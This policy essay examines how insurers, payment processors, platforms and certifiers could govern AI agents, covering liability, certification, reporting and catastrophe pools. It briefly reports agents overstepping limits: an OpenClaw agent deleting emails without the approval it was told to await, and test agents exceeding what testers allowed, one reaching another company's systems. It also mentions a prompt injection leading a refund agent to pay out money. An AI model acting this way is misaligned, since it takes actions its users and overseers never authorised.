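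Employers are often partly responsible when staff use unapproved AI tools. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Among those using unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew. An MIT study described in Fortune (2025) found that staff regularly used personal AI tools in over 90% of companies, while only 40% had bought official subscriptions. The study drew on interviews at 52 organisations and answers from 153 senior leaders, so its percentages may be imprecise.

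An insurer's questionnaire would miss much of this. The retailer could honestly report one refund agent with a $500 limit while someone in customer service had a personal agent reading the same customers' records.

### Open-weight models on private machines

Canale and Soulis point out that a program running an open-weight model on a laptop need not send any traffic to an outside service. The user has no account that the model's developer could suspend. This also makes such use very hard to measure. Counting downloads wouldn't help much, since many people who download a model never give it tools to act with.

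The clearest sign of demand is OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that its designers built it without safety or security guardrails and that it spread rapidly in the United States and China. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. OpenClaw is the software around a model, so users who connect it to a commercial model still depend on that model's developer, while those who use an open-weight model may not depend on any company.

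Chinese authorities responded by restricting its use in banks, government agencies and state-owned enterprises. They could do this because those organisations already answer to the state. A similar order would be much harder to enforce against millions of people using their own laptops.

### Doing without an insurer

The largest AI developers cannot buy nearly as much insurance as they might need. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times that amount, from its own funds.

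Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive can pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, which may then ask questions about safety. Without a reinsurer, no outsider has a say in the coverage, and the captive is unlikely to refuse to insure its parent.

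If OpenAI self-insures, it pays for its own accidents and so avoids the moral hazard of being less careful because an outside insurer pays. The danger is losses too large for the company to pay, and harm for which nobody can make it pay.

Small businesses are more likely to go without cover, by choice or by accident. Because suppliers usually cap their liability, a shop with no insurance bears most of a large loss itself. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant insurance. That would put pressure on a software vendor, but not on a retailer selling shoes to the public. There seems to be no count of firms running agents uninsured. Silent cover makes such firms difficult to count, because a firm may not know whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

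### What happens before release

AI developers use their own agents heavily, without going through a marketplace or integrator. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 Codex produced 99.8% of the company's weekly AI output, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate. The heaviest users had agents running for a combined 60 hours or more a day. Agents produce far more text than chatbots, so the 99.8% overstates how much of the work they have taken over. But legal and recruiting staff were also using Codex as their main AI tool.

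Testing comes even earlier, since nobody can certify or insure a model that doesn't exist yet. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe incidents in 2026 in which agents under test went beyond what the testers had allowed, and in one case got into another company's systems. The developer's own insurer could in theory demand stricter testing, but the threat of losing cover may have little effect, because $300 million of cover is less than 1% of the $40 billion in annualised revenue that Axios reports for OpenAI.

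### When stricter checks protect fewer people

Stricter gatekeeping can increase bypass. Suppose that 70% of deployments go through a platform that stops half of the unsafe ones it handles. It introduces a tougher review that stops 80%, but the review is slow and expensive, and its share of deployments falls to 40%:

before: 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% of unsafe deployments stopped

after: 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%

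The numbers are made up, and a fall this steep would be unusual, but in this example the platform would have a better review and protect fewer people. The Thomson Reuters survey provides weak evidence of such an effect. In it, 41% of people who thought their employer was behind on AI used unauthorised tools, compared with 34% overall. However, keen users of AI may also be more likely to think their employer is behind.

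An expensive review hurts small vendors most because much of its cost is fixed. If certification and repeat tests cost $40,000 a year (another invented figure), a vendor with 2,000 customers pays $20 per customer, while one with 20 customers pays $2,000. Some small vendors would leave the market, and customers would then depend on fewer products, which makes correlated losses more likely.

Delay also costs money. In the earlier pricing example, the retailer's agent caused an expected loss of $20,000 a year. A three-month review that halved this loss would save $10,000 over the first full year of use. If the agent saved the retailer $5,000 a month in staff time, waiting would cost $15,000, so the review would pay off only in the second year. A review would be worth much more for an agent that could expose every customer's address.

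CSIS warns that AI could become uninsurable and that, in the worst case, adoption might stop. This has not happened so far, and rapid growth in business spending on AI suggests that most firms are not waiting for clear insurance cover. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in 2025 that adoption is faster where AI governance is robust. Aon sells help with governance, and well-run companies may simply be better at both governance and adoption, but his claim is a reminder that some checks give buyers the confidence to go ahead.

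### Platforms that compete with the agents they admit

A platform with its own agent has a reason to find fault with other companies' agents. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, which buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, and in May 2026 it made this agent part of Alexa for Shopping. Amazon is also trying to keep other companies' agents out of its own store, as in its case against Perplexity. Genasci Smith and colleagues say that Amazon does not tell users how its agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

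Amazon's security complaints could still be correct. One way to check is to ask whether Amazon would admit a competitor's agent that met every condition its own agent meets. If so, Amazon could publish those conditions and let an outside firm test both agents.

Other kinds of favouritism would be harder to spot. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* suggests that a service could let preferred agents make more requests per minute, or that bot-blocking software could secretly exempt some agents. Chan had seen no evidence of this at the time of writing, and recommended that governments monitor for it before taking stronger measures. Consumer protection agencies could, for example, send different agents to the same website and compare how it treats them.

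### Who holds the rule-makers to account?

If no insurer will cover an agent, its vendor may be unable to demand reasons or go to court, whereas a maker whose product is banned by a government agency can usually do both. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and need not consider the public interest beyond their own losses. State regulators check that insurers can pay claims and treat consumers fairly, but generally don't tell insurers which risks to accept. The AI guidance that American insurance commissioners adopted in December 2023 covers insurers' own use of AI, not the agents they decline to insure.

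CSIS's defence is that lawmakers are often too slow. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s and passed only narrow laws, while insurers could change their requirements at every renewal. But cyber insurers were slow to use that freedom, as their long reliance on questionnaires shows.

### Agents that work only for their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) want to take some of this power away from platforms. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, they distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker. They argue that today's big platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and largely determine what the two sides can do. An agent controlled by such a platform would know its user far better than a search engine does, and could steer them more effectively.

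Their alternative, an "agent advocate", acts only for its user and runs on the user's own machine or in an encrypted private cloud. It might find the same shoes for $20 less at a shop that Amazon's agent has no reason to mention. It could also carry the user's history to a new service, which would make leaving a platform easier. They call for open models, affordable computing power, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking these agents.

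Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty instead, which would also apply to agents that run on a company's servers. Developers and deployers would have to disclose commercial ties and avoid steering users against their interests. They could use a user's data only for the task, unless the user agreed otherwise, and would need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. An AI travel agent would breach this duty if it booked a partner's more expensive hotel without mentioning a cheaper, better-reviewed one.

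The case against platform control is strong, but agent advocates would rely on private, open-weight models, which are the hardest for intermediaries to supervise. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a decentralised system would be riskier. They propose giving agents credentials and setting up clearing houses to guard against fraud in dealings between agents. They doubt that these clearing houses would become the new platforms, because each would do only one job, but card networks also do roughly one job and can set terms for millions of merchants.

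Loyalty also doesn't protect anyone but the user. A shopper's perfectly loyal agent might pester the retailer's refund agent until it pays money the shopper isn't owed. The shopper wouldn't object, so the retailer would still need its spending limits.

### Can gatekeepers be strict and fair?

Open standards let a vendor build one agent that works with many platforms, so no single platform can require its own private format. But open standards can spread weak defaults as well as good ones. Anthropic released MCP, the standard used by the servers on developers' machines, without a built-in way to check whether an agent had permission to use a tool. Later versions added an optional check, which Genasci Smith and colleagues report developers have applied unevenly. A standard meant to make agents safer needs to have such protections on by default.

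A right of appeal would help vendors that a gatekeeper has refused unfairly. At a minimum, the gatekeeper would give its reasons, meet a deadline and let someone independent review the decision. But appeals mostly correct wrongful refusals, because a vendor knows when a platform has refused its agent, while a shopper rarely knows that the platform approved an agent it should have refused. If only vendors can appeal, reviewers will gradually become more lenient. Customers, insurers and competitors should therefore be able to challenge approvals too.

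Gatekeepers could also match their checks to what an agent can do. An agent that drafts refunds for staff might need only a short automated test, while one that pays out $500 at a time would need a transaction cap enforced in code and regular retests. This would spare many small firms the full cost of the checks. It would also tempt vendors to describe their agents as less autonomous than they are, so gatekeepers should check permissions and limits themselves instead of relying on a form.

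The hardest question is how many gatekeepers there should be. With only one certifier, a vendor it treats badly has nowhere else to go. With several, an unsafe vendor can keep trying until one says yes. Suppose each certifier wrongly approves 20% of unsafe agents and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If vendors can try them all, the results are:

| Number of certifiers | Unsafe agents that at least one approves | Safe agents that all of them refuse |
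|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 1% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 67% | Almost none |

A second certifier almost solves the problem of unfair refusals, and each one after that mainly helps unsafe vendors. The table assumes that certifiers make mistakes independently and stay equally strict. Real certifiers would often make the same mistakes, which would weaken both effects, and those that compete for clients have a reason to relax their standards. Letting refused vendors appeal to a second certifier, which would review them from scratch, would produce the same figures as the second row.

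If vendors had to hand over every earlier test report, they would gain less from shopping around, because the next certifier would know which faults to look for. Insurers and card networks could demand this before accepting a certificate. Another option is to assign vendors to certifiers at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors. This would stop vendors from picking the most lenient certifier, but also from picking the fastest or cheapest, a choice small firms would miss the most.

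## Which laws would make intermediaries more effective?

As of December 2026, almost no law specifies what an insurer, a payment processor or a system integrator must require of an AI agent. Existing AI laws apply mostly to developers and deployers, and the European Union has postponed its most demanding rules.

### The law in December 2026

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include sorting CVs, scoring credit and marking exams. The provider, which is the firm that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, give competent people the authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system seems dangerous, they must stop using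 it and tell the provider and the authorities.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Cooley reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties were due to start. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly because Europe's standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that firms would follow, the first of which did not appear until October 2026. A retailer's refund agent does not seem to count as high-risk anyway.

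In July 2025, the European Commission also withdrew its AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused harm. A separate directive now treats software as a product, so a victim of a defective AI system can sue its maker without proving carelessness. CSIS quotes a law professor who thinks this directive keeps the limitations that made the old version largely ineffective.

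The United States relies more on promises. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These auditors will examine developers, so they are unlikely to learn how a shop has set up its agent.

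China is using insurance to speed up AI adoption. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. CSIS reports that the guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised policies, with pilots in three regions. China's largest property insurer, which is state-controlled, already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed copyright or damaged a reputation. CSIS says a lot about how China will expand cover but little about what insurers should require of policyholders in return. Expanding cover without conditions could lead Chinese firms to adopt agents faster and use them less carefully.

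### Strict liability

To get compensation in most countries, people harmed by an AI agent usually have to show that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its agent causes even if the firm was careful. This rule would address two weaknesses of intermediaries. Firms would have more reason to prevent harm to outsiders, and their insurers could no longer save money by helping them look careful in court.

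In the earlier pricing example, if the retailer had to pay for its customers' losses, a $15,000 control would save it $17,500 a year instead of $10,000. But if customers claim back less than two-thirds of what they lose, the retailer is again better off without the control.

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes strict liability for only some AI harms. For catastrophes that no insurer will cover, it proposes expanding punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. Trout and colleagues describe a version in which a firm that narrowly avoided a catastrophe would pay for the larger harm it had risked. Others would limit punitive damages because insurers find them hard to price.

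The best objection to strict liability is that it does not settle which firm should pay. If the retailer pays for everything, it also pays for faults in a model it cannot inspect. Trout favours exclusive liability, where the law names one party and victims can sue only that party. Insurers could then concentrate their money on a single policy instead of each preparing for the same accident. But the other firms would have less reason to be careful.

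### Who should have to buy insurance?

A start-up that could never pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against it. Compulsory insurance would fix this, and insurers would no longer have to worry that a client they had made safer would cancel its policy. Trout compares two ways to design such a law:

| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few of the most advanced developers |
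| Harms covered | Many kinds, often small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not for the named catastrophes |
| Captives | Allowed | Banned |

He expects the broad version to do little for safety. Insurers would spread their attention over thousands of clients and learn about the risk from claims as they came in, while the largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives. The research on drivers suggests that the law could even do harm, since people who are made to buy insurance may become less careful if no insurer monitors them. It would still help victims get paid, which is a separate good reason for such a law.

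The narrow version would give an insurer enough at stake to study each developer closely. But Trout expects few insurers to offer more than $500 million, so developers might be unable to obey the law. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual and, if they don't, requiring insurers to form a joint underwriting association like the one for nuclear plants.

Neither version would do much about the retailer's $500 limit. An insurance requirement for particular uses, which *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends, could do more. For example, a law could require cover for any agent that moves customers' savings, and the insurer could then insist on payment caps.

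### Reporting what went wrong

CSIS proposes two reporting systems to give insurers the data on failures that they lack. The first would be a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modelled on one that NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year, because NASA removes their names and reporting gives them some protection from penalties. The second would be compulsory reporting of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Under an Illinois law from July 2026, developers of the most advanced models have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

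Supporters of the idea include AIUC and its critics Schwarcz and Wolff, who disagree about almost everything else in this field. Trout and colleagues add that insurers could demand a structured report before settling a large claim. They also want governments to change the rules of evidence so that companies have less reason to hide their investigations.

CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to publish than software vulnerabilities, since learning that an AI made up a medical code doesn't help an attacker. But a report of how a prompt injection made a refund agent pay out money would show thieves how to do the same, so the incident database would have to withhold such details until vendors had fixed the problem.

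A more serious objection is that failure counts mean little without usage figures. Suppose firms report 40 wrong payments by one platform's agents and 10 by another's. If the first platform's agents made 40 million payments and the second's made one million, the second platform has ten times the failure rate. A reporting law should also collect usage figures, at least from platforms and payment processors, which already have them.

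### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organisation is a private body with a government licence to check AI systems against safety standards. It would give insurers evidence about a client without each insurer having to run its own tests. In June 2026 Connecticut passed the first law to license these organisations. From July 2027 the state can license up to five verifiers in a pilot. The state decides which harms to prevent, and the verifiers work out the technical criteria. Firms can choose whether to take part, but a successful verification will carry some weight as evidence if they are sued.

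An Ohio bill, still in committee in early August, would go further. Courts would presume that a verified firm was not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked. A victim could overcome this only with clear and convincing evidence that the firm had deliberately acted wrongly, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk it discovered later. A firm that was merely careless might not have to pay. Its insurer would then face fewer claims and have less reason to check the agent. Trout and colleagues warn against letting a certificate give a firm immunity and replace the insurer's scrutiny with something cruder. Connecticut's version seems better because the court can still consider other evidence.

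Illinois and New York require the most advanced developers to get outside audits, but neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence. The US House of Representatives' discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes independent verification. According to CSIS, companies that develop the most advanced models and have over $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months. For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and could probably still make rules for integrators and payment processors.

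The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies. CSIS, whose report was funded by the non-profit that developed the verifier model, replies that verifiers would need a licence. It adds that Connecticut and Ohio would ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in the firms they check. Those rules help, but verifiers would still want their clients to hire them again. Random assignment and pooled fees, as in the Gujarat experiment, would address this, but CSIS mentions neither in its account of the two states' plans.

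### Registering agents and buying certified ones

Card networks can trace only the agents that register with them. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a wider system, similar to car number plates, in which a third-party registry would give each agent an identifier linked to the person or company responsible for it. A shop could check that the identifier exists without learning who is responsible, and the registry would reveal the name if the agent caused harm. For a large transfer, a bank could also ask the registry what the agent's owner has authorised it to do.

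Registration would make it easier to attribute harm and to connect an agent's record at one firm with its record at another. But people would lose some privacy and convenience, and a registry would have to keep track of agents that copy themselves or merge. The strongest objection is that the most dangerous agents would not register. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrency, where there may be nobody to check an identifier or reverse a payment.

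The system might not need a new law, since Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start it with existing technical standards. Chan also expects private firms to build most such infrastructure, because customers want agents they can control. He thinks governments are clearly needed only to let agents prove a link to an official ID. He sees a stronger case for government action, such as an emergency mechanism that pauses many agents at once, on risks that spread between firms.

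Governments can also influence the market as customers. Trout and colleagues recommend that they recognise effective private standards in their procurement rules. If a city bought benefits agents only from certified vendors, vendors would have a reason to get certified even if no insurer asked. This would strengthen voluntary standards, which tend to attract firms that are already careful.

However, a city that accepts any certificate may help entrench a weak standard. AIUC-1, for instance, doesn't specify the size of the transaction cap, so the city should set its own cap and approval rules in the contract. It should also accept certificates from more than one organisation. Procurement rules don't affect vendors that never sell to governments.

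### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

None of these measures would let an ordinary insurer pay for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars. The usual model for such losses is the Price-Anderson Act, which covers American nuclear accidents in three layers. Ordinary insurers provide the first layer, which Trout and colleagues put at about $500 million. The nuclear industry collectively pays the second, which they put at about $13 billion, and the government is the third. In a $20 billion accident, insurers would pay $0.5 billion and the industry $13 billion, leaving $6.5 billion for the government to deal with.

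The second layer is the most useful for safety. Plant owners pay into it after an accident, even one at another owner's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. An AI version might have a similar first layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. But about 100 reactors share the nuclear pool, at roughly $130 million each, whereas six AI developers sharing a $20 billion pool would each owe over $3 billion, possibly while the accident was driving away their customers.

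Terrorism insurance follows a different model. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some borrowers could no longer buy the insurance their loans required, and major building projects stopped. In 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks, and insurers began offering cover again. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after a bombing campaign. Trout and colleagues call the American programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They report that the Price-Anderson system, by contrast, has earned the government a modest profit.

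A mutual could provide part of the industry layer. The most advanced developers would own it and insure one another, as nuclear operators do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It could fund safety research that no single developer would pay for, and borrow engineers from its members to inspect the others. But its members would be fierce competitors with secrets to protect, and they would all benefit from low standards if they were liable only for carelessness. Trout therefore thinks a mutual would work better under strict liability.

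CSIS cites Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies are already paying some claims. CSIS replies that a government backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. But a backstop can make firms less careful even if it never pays out. A better argument for one is that governments would probably have to step in after a disaster anyway, and if they agree to do so beforehand, they can charge for the protection and set safety conditions.

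The law would also have to define in advance what counts as a catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and they didn't settle until January 2024.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) raises two further objections. Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good. National schemes also fit AI poorly because its harms cross borders. If a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, an American fund might pay them nothing.

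### A hundred reactors and a million customers

A more basic weakness of the nuclear comparison is that AI agents are much harder to find and inspect than reactors. America has few reactors, and their locations are well known. OpenAI alone has more than a million business customers, and nobody has a list of the agents they run. If one engineer could inspect 50 sites a year, 100 reactors would need two engineers, while a million deployments would need 20,000. People can also copy open-weight models onto laptops.

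Trout's narrow requirement avoids this problem because it applies to developers, who, like nuclear reactors, are easy to find. Insuring developers makes sense for catastrophes that depend mainly on what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but less sense for accidents that depend on how people use the model. A nuclear operator runs the plant it insures, so the law can reasonably put most of the responsibility on it. With AI agents, the developer trains the model and the deployer decides what it may do. An insurer that covers only the developer cannot inspect a retailer's settings, and making the developer solely liable would give the retailer little reason to keep its limit at $500.

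### When would a rule only move the responsibility?

Regulating developers directly works better when the danger arises before any intermediary is involved, because only the developer can test a model before release, protect it from theft or control how its own staff use it. A rule for intermediaries helps when a risk depends on settings that the developer never sees but the intermediary can see and change. The table applies this distinction to some possible rules.

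| Possible rule | Who must obey | Can that firm see the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce a daily cap on an agent's refunds | Payment processor | Yes, if the retailer identifies the agent |
| Check that each refund was deserved | Payment processor | No, it doesn't know what the customer returned |
| Switch on logs and spending limits by default | Platform | Yes |
| Pay for losses caused by excessive permissions | System integrator | Yes, if it set them up |
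| Pay for losses caused by a hidden fault in the model | System integrator | Only if the developer shares what it knows |
| Prevent a model from helping to make weapons | Insurer | Only through the developer's tests |

A payment processor that had to check every refund would probably block agents altogether or raise its fees to cover the fines. It would not get better at telling whether a customer had returned the goods.

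The EU has tried to deal with this problem by requiring the original provider of an AI system to share information with a company that takes over its responsibilities. Suppose an integrator adapts a general-purpose AI system to decide which of the retailer's customers may buy on credit. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the integrator would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties. The original provider would have to give the integrator technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and let it run tests.

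This rule is sensible but has a large exception, because the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An integrator that did so anyway would still have the duties but no right to the help. It would have to rely on a separate rule that providers and their suppliers must agree in writing on what information to share, but a ten-person agency has little bargaining power against a large developer. A lawmaker who wanted integrators to take on such work safely could require developers to tell any integrator they certify about known faults.

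Governments could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, as Trout and colleagues suggest. No private tester could produce those scores, and an insurer could use them to set a developer's premium without seeing the secret details.
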